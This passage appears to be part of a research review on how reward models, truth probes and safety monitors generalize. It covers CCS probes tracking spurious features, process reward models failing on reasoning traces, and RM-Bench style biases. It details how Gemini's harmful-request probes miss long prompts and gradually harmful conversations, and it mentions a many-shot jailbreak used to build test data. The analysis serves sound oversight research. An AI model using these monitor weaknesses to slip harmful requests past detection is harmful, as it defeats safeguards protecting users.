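| CCS probe | Unlabeled hard examples | Finds a direction that gives a claim and its negation opposite, confident answers |
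| Principal-component probe | Unlabeled hard examples | Finds the direction along which the differences between positive and negative copies vary most |
| "Larger than" probe | Labeled easy examples | Fits a direction to statements that one number is larger than another |
| Hybrid probe | Both | Minimizes the CCS loss on hard examples and an ordinary labeled loss on easy ones |
| Ensembles | Easy examples, hard examples or both | Add up the weighted scores of many random or principal-component probes |

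The ensembles use many directions in the hope that at least one tracks the truth. In one version, each probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. In another, a probe's weight depends on its AUROC on the "larger than" statements. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance.

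Canavan and colleagues estimated performance ceilings by training a probe on correct labels for the hard task and by prompting with correctly labeled examples. They also used labels in two ways that a developer could not. They used correct labels to decide which end of a label-free probe's direction meant "true," as Burns and colleagues did, and they chose the network layer where CCS worked best on ordinary GSM8K problems. Both choices favor the probes, which would probably do worse in real use than in the results below.

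### Misleading features

Earlier work had shown that label-free probes could learn the wrong feature. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe for any yes-or-no feature can achieve zero CCS loss. For example, suppose h is 1 when a prompt ends in "Banana" and 0 when it ends in "Shed." A probe that outputs h for the positive copy of the prompt and 1 − h for the negative copy makes both terms of the loss zero, whatever the right answer is.

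The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so they added one of the two words at random to each movie review prompt and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at identifying positive reviews fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion.

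Canavan and colleagues extended this work to prompting, easy-to-hard training and more realistic features. In one test, the model compared a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. They added a sentence in which the user reports a professor's answer, which matched a randomly chosen solution. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of a randomly chosen solution instead shifted most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and changing its tense shifted it by at most 2.

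A 10-point drop in accuracy can reflect a much larger change in behavior, because the professor is right half the time. If a method with 80 percent accuracy started following the professor on a third of the pairs and judged the rest as before, its accuracy would fall only to 70 percent.

One objection to the professor test is that a small model has some reason to defer to a professor if it can't work through a problem step by step. Professors are usually right, and nothing in the prompt indicates that this one's answers are random. The result still matters for supervising models on hard tasks, because these methods are meant to find out what the model knows when human experts are wrong.

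Political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact provide a test without this problem. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers tracked political leaning. When they asked whether it was factually correct, the answers tracked political leaning more closely than truth, except with ensembles of principal-component probes. An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information needed to judge many of these statements, but that alone would make its answers random and wouldn't make them track political leaning.

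When Canavan and colleagues asked which comments from news sites were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked general toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. The ensembles that had resisted political leaning failed on these comments, and bootstrapped prompting had already failed on the political statements. A developer without labels would not know which method to trust on a new dataset.

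Labels from an easy task did not solve the problem either. The easy task used statements about the sizes of numbers, which don't mention professors or political parties, so a probe can fit them perfectly without learning to ignore those features. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related ambiguity in a truth probe's training data, which doesn't separate the truth from a prescribed answer. The probe therefore fails, even though the activations still represent the truth linearly.

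Canavan and colleagues suggest that this pattern occurs because a professor's opinion is more salient to the model than tense. But they infer salience from the drop in accuracy itself, so predicting which features will cause trouble would need an independent measure of salience. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* had proposed handling salient features by normalizing the activations separately within clusters, but this made no appreciable difference in the professor test.

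### Unbalanced training data

In theory, label-free probes should fail when nearly all their training examples have the same label. Subtracting the average activations of the positive and negative copies is meant to cancel the effect of the added word. But if every claim in the training set is correct, every positive copy is true and every negative copy is false, so the subtraction should also remove the difference between true and false.

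On GSM8K, the CCS and principal-component probes did perform much worse when all the training solutions were correct. But when all of them were incorrect, the probes worked as well as they did with balanced data, or better. The theoretical argument applies equally to both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Wrong solutions may vary in how obviously wrong they are. That variation would remain after the subtraction and could give a probe something to learn from, while correct solutions would vary less. Canavan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

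In a more realistic test, most methods had trouble distinguishing malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on mostly safe examples. *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, a companion post by the same researchers, attributes some of this trouble to distracting features such as length.

Imbalance is a smaller problem for reward models that compare two responses, because a developer can include each pair in both orders, which makes "the first response is better" true exactly half the time. Imbalance matters more for a classifier that judges responses one at a time, especially if it has to find rare violations.

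### Questions with no right answer

For the third test, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect solutions low scores, and opinions scores in between. They measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

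where G is the set of scores for math solutions, P is the set for political claims, and μ is the average of each set. If both sets have the same average, and the variance is 4 for math and 1 for politics, relative confidence is 80 percent. If the two distributions are identical, it is 50 percent.

Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60 percent, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math solutions. If the political and math scores have the same average, a result of 60 percent means that the political scores are about 82 percent as spread out as the math scores. A method can therefore separate right from wrong solutions well and still assign confident scores on matters of opinion.

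Low values can come from two mistakes. CCS mostly learned to distinguish math from politics, which makes the difference between the averages large. Bootstrapped prompting treated opinions as facts and, according to the companion post, classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. If a developer used such a classifier as a reward model, training would push the policy toward liberal opinions as well as correct arithmetic.

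Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the first mistake is partly due to the artificial dataset, because math solutions and political opinions are very easy to tell apart. A mixture of solvable and unsolvable research questions would be a better test. Still, a probe trained with correct labels for the math and a target of 0.5 for the opinions performed well, so the model's activations contained enough information to do the task.

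### Fine-tuned methods

Canavan and colleagues tested only prompts and probes, so their results do not directly cover the fine-tuned versions of ICM or the LoRA fine-tuning that GENIES used. Fine-tuning is unlikely to solve the problem completely, given LoRA's failures on the GENIES probing shifts. But it can use information that a single direction misses, and it may benefit more from combining several weak sources of evidence.

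*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* provides some support for this. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model using labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter one. They measured how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels each method closed. On chat preferences, two researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods, including unsupervised elicitation, and the best closed 23 percent of the gap.

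One method the agents developed closed 93 percent of the gap. It trains a CCS probe, uses the weak model's labels to decide which end of the probe's direction means "better," and gives more weight to examples on which the probe and the weak model agree. It then fine-tunes the strong model, rewarding confident predictions that reverse when the two responses are swapped. The weak labels provide some information about the intended concept that CCS lacks on its own, as the easy labels do in the hybrid methods Canavan and colleagues tried.

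However, the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the gain may reflect tuning to the test data. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied another of the agents' best ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 and a production preference dataset, accuracy rose by half a point, within the noise. That method uses the pretrained model's preferences to correct unreliable labels, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct much.

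## Trained scorers applied to reasoning traces, agent runs and long inputs

Most of the tests so far use short, finished responses. Developers also train scorers for partial solutions to mathematics problems, runs of AI agents and prompts of up to a million tokens. After training, a scorer may be given answers written by a new model, problems that are harder or from a new subject, or inputs far longer than any training example. Four studies published in 2026 tested these changes under controlled conditions.

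### Process reward models and reasoning models

Early results suggested that process reward models, which score each step of a solution, still work under modest distribution shifts. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), such a model chose among 100 answers to each of 224 new science and mathematics exam questions, and did better than majority voting or a reward model trained only on final answers. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) reports that process reward models trained on one weak model's solutions also helped select solutions from stronger models.

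Using a reasoning model to write the solutions is a bigger change, because it writes a long chain of thought before answering. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov et al., 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM could guide such models. According to *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025), this process reward model was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an ordinary mathematics model. At each step, the reasoning model wrote five candidate continuations, each ending at a blank line. The process reward model scored all five, and the highest-scoring one became part of the solution.

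The table gives accuracy in percent, first for a single unguided attempt and then with guidance.

| Policy | Type | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | Ordinary | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | Ordinary | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Ordinary | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
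| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reasoning | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |

Guidance raised all 12 results for the ordinary models and lowered eight of the nine for the reasoning models. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which rose from 24 to 41.5 percent on OlympiadBench, although it had solved only 32 percent of those problems when given four unguided attempts. This result contradicts the paper's statement that guidance consistently failed to help reasoning models, and may be a mistake.

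Choosing steps at random would leave accuracy roughly unchanged, so a real decline would mean that the process reward model preferred worse steps. But most of the declines are small, so the results are better evidence that guidance failed to help than that it did harm. On MATH500, the drops for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B are within the sampling error, which is about 2 percentage points for 500 problems. Qwen3-8B also had little room to improve there, since four attempts solved only 75 percent of the problems. The DeepSeek model did have room to improve on MATH500, from 54 percent with one attempt to 65 percent with four, but guidance still lowered its accuracy.

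Splitting solutions at blank lines may have contributed. A paragraph in an ordinary solution usually moves the derivation forward. When Dontsov and colleagues asked for the value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, Qwen3-8B grouped the terms into 50 pairs and got −50, then tested the method on shorter series and considered several alternatives. A fragment containing only a question about whether the last line was right is neither correct nor incorrect, but the process reward model must still score it. Long traces also involve many more selections. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* describes how larger searches guided by process reward models reach unfamiliar partial solutions that wrongly receive high scores.

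### What the linear probes showed

Dontsov and colleagues used linear probes to study how the process reward model arrived at its scores. The probes predicted the reward model's own final score from its activations at a given layer, whereas the probes in GENIES were meant to identify good responses. For each policy, they collected 12,000 steps, fitted a linear regression at every layer and measured R², the share of the variation in scores that the regression explained.

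For ordinary solutions, R² was near zero in the early layers and peaked in the second half of the network, but for reasoning traces it was already above 0.6 at the second of 28 layers. A network has done little processing by its second layer, so much of the score on reasoning traces was predictable from fairly superficial features. Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the process reward model was matching shallow patterns instead of evaluating the mathematics.

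That is plausible, but the probes can't establish it. R² kept rising through the later layers, so the network was still adding information. For some fragments of a reasoning trace, the score predicted from surface features may also be correct, since a remark such as "Hmm" contains no mathematics to evaluate. Checking this would require correct labels for the individual steps.

Dontsov and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to find 50 features that were more active on reasoning traces than on ordinary solutions. Forty of them responded to formatting, such as whitespace, punctuation and special characters. The search would tend to find such features because the two kinds of text are formatted differently. The researchers did not remove these features to see whether the scores changed, so the result shows that the network represents formatting, but not how much formatting affects the score.

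Guidance helped DeepSeekMath on all three benchmarks. That model had also been trained with reinforcement learning, but it had not learned to write long chains of thought. This suggests that the style of the traces caused the problem, though the evidence comes from only one model.

### Critics predict expected reward

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, kept the policy fixed and changed the problems. Their scorers were critics, which predict how much reward a policy will receive on average if it continues from a given point. If the reward R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the value of a partial solution s under a policy π is

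V(s) = E[R | s, π]

V(s) is the probability that the policy will correctly finish the partial solution s. Some reinforcement learning methods use it to assign credit within a long answer. In the version that Shan and colleagues used, the credit for what the policy writes after s is R − V(s), before normalization, where R is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. If the policy succeeds 60 percent of the time from s, a success gets 0.4 and a failure gets −0.6. Simpler methods have no critic to estimate V(s) and give every token in an answer the same credit, so they penalize the correct early steps of a solution that later goes wrong.

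A critic predicts expected reward, which is a different task from ranking two answers. To rank two finished answers to a mathematics problem, a reward model only has to identify which one is correct. A critic must also account for how capable the policy is, because the same half-finished solution might have a value of 0.9 for a strong policy and 0.2 for a weak one. Its scores also need to be accurate in absolute terms, while ranking only requires scores to be in the right order.

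Predicting whether a model will succeed therefore takes more than knowledge of mathematics. Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate an 8-billion-parameter model's chances of success, and gave it the model's size and average success rate. GPT-5's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for a critic with only 8 billion parameters that was trained on the model's actual results.

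### Scalar and generative critics on new problems

Shan and colleagues mainly compared a scalar critic, which the paper calls discriminative, with a generative critic, which writes out its reasoning and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10 that is then divided by 10. Both critics started from Qwen3 base models and learned from partial solutions that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote for problems in DeepScaleR, a mathematics dataset. To estimate the true value of each partial solution, the researchers had the policy finish it many times and averaged the rewards.

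| Test problems | Shift from training | Scalar critic's squared error | Generative critic's squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH500 | Easier mathematics | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Harder mathematics | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA | General science | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's relative advantage was more than twice as large on AIME 2024 and GPQA as on familiar problems. Shan and colleagues conclude that it learned patterns that transfer better. One possible reason is that a single pass through a network allows only a fixed number of sequential computations, while written reasoning allows more. Consistent with this, scalar critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had similar errors on familiar data, while generative critics improved with size.

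The percentages probably overstate how steadily the advantage grows. Both critics had lower errors on AIME 2024 than on familiar problems, although AIME problems are harder, probably because the policy fails most of them and a prediction near zero is usually close to the truth. Errors on different datasets are therefore not directly comparable. The absolute gap between the critics' errors was largest on MATH500, at 0.052, and about half that on AIME 2024 and GPQA.

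The generative critic's prompt also gave it extra information, the policy's average success rate. Shan and colleagues do not specify whether they updated that figure for each new dataset. If they did, it could explain part of the critic's advantage on those datasets. On familiar problems, the information about the policy reduced the error only modestly, from 0.058 to 0.051.

Shan and colleagues also tested ranking, which is closer to what reward models do. Given two possible next segments of a solution, the generative critic identified the better one 71.1 percent of the time and the scalar critic 60.4 percent. With eight candidates, their accuracies were 33.2 and 20.4 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for chance. These problems also came from DeepScaleR, so the study did not test whether the ranking advantage grows on unfamiliar problems.

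Using the generative critic instead of a scalar critic had a modest effect on the trained policy. Average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9 percent in a single run with the generative critic, compared with an average of 50.9 percent over three runs with the scalar critic. Each training iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation with the generative critic.

### Agent runs by new policies and on new benchmarks

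Only one of the four studies changed both the author and the task. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) trained a scorer to predict whether an AI agent's run would succeed. A run alternates between actions, such as a call to a booking system, and observations, such as the system's reply. A text encoder with fixed weights converts each action and observation into a list of 3,072 numbers. A small trained network combines these lists into one vector, z, for the whole run.

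For each new task, the scorer needs labeled examples, usually four successful runs and four failed ones. It averages the vectors for each group to get c₁ for success and c₀ for failure. If d is the distance between two vectors, the predicted probability of success is

p = exp(−d(z, c₁)) / [exp(−d(z, c₁)) + exp(−d(z, c₀))]

A run at distance 1 from the successful average and 2 from the failed one gets a probability of 0.73.

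The training data came from three policies (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-5-mini) on three benchmarks covering customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. Each policy attempted each task 50 times. Gill and colleagues kept only tasks with both successes and failures, and they reserved a third of the tasks for testing. The table gives the average AUROC on the test tasks, calculated from Gill and colleagues' detailed results.

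| Runs used for training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.771 |
| One other policy, same benchmark | 0.795 |
| Two other policies, same benchmark | 0.835 |
| The tested policy, same benchmark | 0.858 |
| All three policies, one other benchmark | 0.720 |
| All three policies, two other benchmarks | 0.734 |

The untrained network does well because it still receives informative text embeddings and eight labeled runs per task. Compared with that baseline, training on one other policy adds 0.02, about a quarter of what training on the tested policy adds, and training on two other policies adds 0.06, about three quarters. Variety among the training policies therefore seems to matter a great deal.

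Gill and colleagues attribute this improvement to variety alone, since every policy attempted tasks from the same set. But they trained only on tasks that a policy had both solved and failed at least eight times. On the function-calling benchmark, 36 tasks met that condition for GPT-5-mini and 93 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding DeepSeek's runs to GPT-5-mini's therefore also added new tasks, which may account for some of the improvement.

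Training the scorer on other benchmarks gave worse results than not training it, by 0.01 to 0.07 across all nine combinations. The network had apparently learned to ignore distinctions that mattered on the new benchmark. When the training data included all three benchmarks, the scorer did almost as well on each as one trained on that benchmark alone, so the problem was missing coverage.

Gill and colleagues also used the scorer in reinforcement learning with Qwen3-8B, a policy that was not part of the scorer's training. When the scorer's confidence in its prediction reached a set threshold, the customer-service run stopped early and the prediction replaced the real reward. Normal training raised the policy's success rate from 20.8 to 35.0 percent. With a threshold of 80 percent and labeled examples collected in advance from a larger Qwen model, training used 47.3 percent less computation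 and reached 31.9 percent. The gap from normal training was within the variation between training runs. Lowering the threshold to 70 percent cut computation by 63 percent, but the success rate reached only 28.3 percent.

### Probes on long inputs and conversations

A scorer can also fail when the author and the task stay the same but the form of the input changes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with harmful activities. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work. Such probes monitor prompts rather than rank responses, but they face the same problem as a reward model used outside its training distribution.

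The training set contained about 3,200 prompts, nearly all of them short. Only 41 were harmful conversations with several turns. The tests included prompts of up to about a million tokens, consisting mostly of text irrelevant to the request, and conversations that gradually became harmful. The researchers used short prompts to set each probe's decision threshold.

The designs differ mainly in how they combine information across tokens. A mean probe averages a score over the whole prompt. If 100 relevant tokens each score 10 and all the others score zero, the average is 1 in a 1,000-token prompt and about 0.001 in a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe learns to give relevant tokens more weight, but a very large number of irrelevant ones can still outweigh them.

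Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a false alarm occurs in 0.1 percent of 1,000-token prompts and about 59 percent of 900,000-token prompts. A rolling-window probe is a compromise that takes the highest weighted average over any stretch of 10 tokens, so one unusual token is less likely to trigger it.

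| Method | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| MultiMax probe (highest token scores) | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
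| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The rolling-window probe handled long prompts almost as well as an attention probe trained on them, which cost 22 times as much to train. An automated search also found a probe that did well on long prompts, but the search used some long prompts to compare designs, so the probe's success does not come from short data alone. The main rolling-window probe's results may also be slightly inflated, because Kramár and colleagues selected it after comparing test results.

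No probe design worked well on conversations. The probes with acceptable false-alarm rates missed more than a quarter of the harmful conversations, despite having a few in their training data. This may be because the evidence is spread over several turns, leaving no single passage for a probe to detect. The false-alarm rates are also imprecise, because the test seems to have contained only 61 harmless conversations (all the rates are multiples of 1/61).

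Using a language model as the monitor does not guarantee more robustness. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55 percent of harmful long prompts. Kramár and colleagues used the rolling-window probe for most prompts and sent the roughly 8 percent with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower overall error, although the error bars were wide.

### New authors compared with new tasks

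A new author was clearly an easier shift for the agent scorer than a new benchmark, while the process reward model had trouble with new authors even though the task was still mathematics. One likely reason is that the two scorers receive different information. Gill and colleagues left out the agents' private reasoning and represented each action by an embedding of its meaning, so two policies that take similar actions give the scorer similar inputs. The process reward model reads the entire trace, including digressions and formatting habits. The agent scorer also gets eight labeled runs for each task, usually from the policy being scored, so it can adjust to a new author in a way that an ordinary reward model cannot.

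How much the author matters therefore probably depends on how different the new text looks to the scorer. In some support of this, Chen, Wang and colleagues found in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* that process reward models trained on mathematics can transfer to programming, and that these models prefer solutions with similar underlying reasoning patterns. A change of subject may be easier for such a model to handle than a change in the style of solution.

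*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the process reward models of the time performed poorly outside mathematics. *ContextPRM* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limitation and attributes it partly to a shortage of training data in other subjects.

The evidence about reasoning models is more limited because Dontsov and colleagues tested one process reward model and one way of dividing traces into steps. They did not retrain the model on reasoning traces, which would be the most direct test of whether unfamiliar style caused the failure. The finding that a generative critic's advantage grows with the shift also comes from one study with one policy, although it agrees with the earlier evidence that generative reward models do better on unfamiliar physics questions.

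Kramár and colleagues repeated their comparison of probe designs with another model, Gemma 2 9B, on public datasets whose training and test data came from the same distribution. The ordinary attention probe did as well as any of the newer designs. A developer who compared probes only on data like the training data would have had no reason to reject the attention probe, the design that missed 88 percent of harmful long prompts.

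## RM-Bench: small errors and distracting style

Even a test on unfamiliar data can overstate a reward model's accuracy if the correct responses also look better than the wrong ones. A style confound is a feature, such as length or formatting, that affects the score but has no bearing on correctness. Unlike most earlier benchmarks, RM-Bench varies style and correctness separately.

### The flaw in RewardBench

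*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark for reward models, with about 3,000 response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Much of its chat section pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's. In one subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses and Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot, wrote the rejected ones. GPT-4 Turbo's answers are usually better and also more polished, so a reward model can pick them out without evaluating their content.

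The 447 math pairs have a similar problem, because a person wrote each correct solution and a language model wrote each wrong one. *AceMath* (2024) points out that the human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed, which may partly explain accuracies above 95 percent. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that formatting is an even simpler giveaway, since the correct solution often puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one puts it after "# Answer."

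In RewardMath, a later test, reward models choose between a GPT-4 rewrite of the correct solution and nine wrong solutions written by language models. Most reward models picked the correct one about 30 percent of the time or less. Random guessing would succeed 10 percent of the time, but a model that scored the correct solution above each wrong one 95 percent of the time, independently, would pick it 63 percent of the time. So the larger number of candidates probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

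Other parts of RewardBench are better controlled. Its 984 programming pairs contrast correct code with buggy code, and its Chat Hard section includes responses designed to fool AI judges. RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar reward model, scored 96.9 percent on the ordinary chat section and 58.1 percent on Chat Hard.

RewardBench scores have since become less informative. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that as models improved from about 80 to over 90 percent on RewardBench, their results on other benchmarks did not consistently improve. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that the top RewardBench models were all brittle to small input changes that preserved the meaning or the correct ranking.

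### How RM-Bench makes its pairs

Liu, Yao and colleagues built RM-Bench so that the same model usually writes both responses. The table gives the number of prompts in the released version.

| Domain | Prompts | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o's answer | The same answer with a factual error inserted |
| Math | 529 | A correct GPT-4o solution | An incorrect GPT-4o solution |
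| Code | 228 | A GPT-4o program that passes its tests | A GPT-4o program that fails them |
| Safety, should answer | 157 | GPT-4o's helpful answer | A refusal from GPT-4o, instructed to be overcautious |
| Safety, should refuse | 284 | GPT-4o's refusal | A harmful answer from an uncensored Llama 3.1 8B |

For chat, the researchers started with 519 factual prompts and used a many-shot jailbreak to make GPT-4o insert errors into the answers. The jailbreak prompt contains 23 examples of corrupting a sentence, one of which changes the number of cruciate ligaments in the human knee from two to three. Human annotators then checked that each original answer was correct and that the inserted error was an error, and the researchers dropped any prompt that failed either check.

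For math and code, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each problem several times and graded the answers with an answer key or unit tests. They kept only the problems that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This produces natural mistakes instead of planted ones, but it leaves out problems that GPT-4o always or never solved. The safety prompts that deserve an answer sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

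The Schrödinger's cat example shows the two weaknesses that RM-Bench tests for. The one changed word barely affected the reward model's score, and the model scored the longer wrong answer above the correct one.

### Three styles and nine comparisons

Each response in RM-Bench comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The original responses are the Markdown versions. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make the plain versions, then summarized those to make the concise ones.

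Pairing every chosen style with every rejected style gives nine comparisons per prompt, which form a 3 × 3 matrix. Here is an invented example, with accuracy in percent.

| Chosen response | Concise rejected | Detailed rejected | Markdown rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 70 | 28 | 18 |
| Detailed | 90 | 72 | 44 |
| Markdown | 95 | 85 | 74 |

Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal, where both responses have the same style: (70 + 72 + 74)/3 = 72 percent. Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct response has the more elaborate style: (90 + 95 + 85)/3 = 90 percent. Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style: (28 + 18 + 44)/3 = 30 percent. The overall average is 64 percent.

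This invented model can often recognize the correct answer when both answers have the same style, but style usually outweighs correctness when the two conflict. For example, if a reward model adds 1 point for a correct answer and 2 points for Markdown, it will always score a wrong answer in Markdown above a correct one in plain text, even though it detects the error.

Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 50 percent, so a hard accuracy well below that shows that the reward model systematically scores wrong responses above correct ones. If its easy accuracy is also high, style is the likely reason, since the easy and hard cells contain the same prompts and mostly the same facts.

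The overall average can hide this bias. A scorer that always chose the more elaborate style would get 100 percent on the easy cells, about 50 percent on the normal ones and zero on the hard ones. Its average would be 50 percent, the same as random guessing.

Reward models probably learn much of this bias from preference data. In open preference datasets, the longer response is chosen 56 to 63 percent of the time, and reward models turn that mild imbalance into a strong preference for length, as Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) explain in *Patterning in Practice*.

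### Results in 2024

The table shows five of the models that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested, with accuracy in percent.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 | 63.5 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B reward model, Chatbot Arena data | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |

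The Skywork model had the best overall average, and its 46.6 percent accuracy on the hard cells, averaged across domains, became the paper's headline result. Its hard accuracy was 34 percent on chat, 28 percent on math and 31 percent on code, so it must have been about 93 percent on safety. On chat, math and code, where correctness depends on facts or reasoning, the model preferred the more elaborate wrong answer about two times in three.

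RM-Mistral-7B scored 96.9 percent on RewardBench's chat section and a similar 94 percent on the easy cells of RM-Bench's chat prompts. But it scored 66 percent when style was equal and only 13 percent on the hard cells, a weakness that had not shown up on RewardBench. The Tulu model in the last row judged almost entirely by style.

SOLAR has the opposite bias, toward short, plain answers, since it did better on the hard cells than on the easy ones. This bias raises hard accuracy, so high hard accuracy is good evidence of resistance to style only if easy accuracy is also high.

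Size helped little, as the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron had a slightly lower average than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. Nemotron also scores correctness and verbosity separately, which should in principle keep one from affecting the other. But its correctness scores clearly distinguished right from wrong responses only on safety prompts. On math and code, the scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily.

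### Models trained with direct preference optimization

Liu, Yao and colleagues also compared ordinary scalar reward models with ones trained using direct preference optimization (DPO). Both kinds started from a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model and used the same four preference datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Preference data | Scalar, average | DPO, average | DPO without reference, average | Scalar, hard | DPO, hard |
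|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 | 23.7 | 37.2 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 | 45.4 | 25.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 | 15.5 | 29.5 |

DPO averaged 2 to 5 points higher with every dataset. It was also 2 to 9 points more accurate when style was equal, so its advantage does not come only from different style preferences. On the hard cells, DPO did better with three datasets but 20 points worse with Nectar. The DPO model trained on HH-RLHF scored only 53.6 percent on the easy cells, so its high accuracy on the hard cells partly reflects a preference for short answers.

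The researchers suggest that DPO's advantage comes from the comparison its implicit reward makes with the earlier "reference" model. When they left that comparison out, averages fell by 6 to 14 points. A likely reason is that a response's raw log-probability gets lower with every token, which penalizes long responses regardless of content. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes much of that penalty.

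The comparison covers only one base model, so it doesn't establish that DPO models generalize better. Razin and colleagues found that implicit reward models often generalized worse when wording changed, and Lambert and colleagues found that DPO models did poorly on established preference test sets. The training data also sometimes mattered more than the training method. Hard accuracy among the four DPO models ranged from 25 to 70 percent.

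### Problems with the design

Rewriting a response in a different style can change its content. In one of the paper's examples, a program must round halves away from zero. The short wrong answer just calls Python's built-in rounding function, but both longer versions also falsely claim that this function rounds halves away from zero, which is an extra mistake that a reward model could detect. In a safety example about a video game, the short rejected response is only a refusal, while the Markdown version adds tips on teamwork and fair play. The correctness checks that Liu, Yao and colleagues describe apply to GPT-4o's original responses, before it produced the shorter versions.

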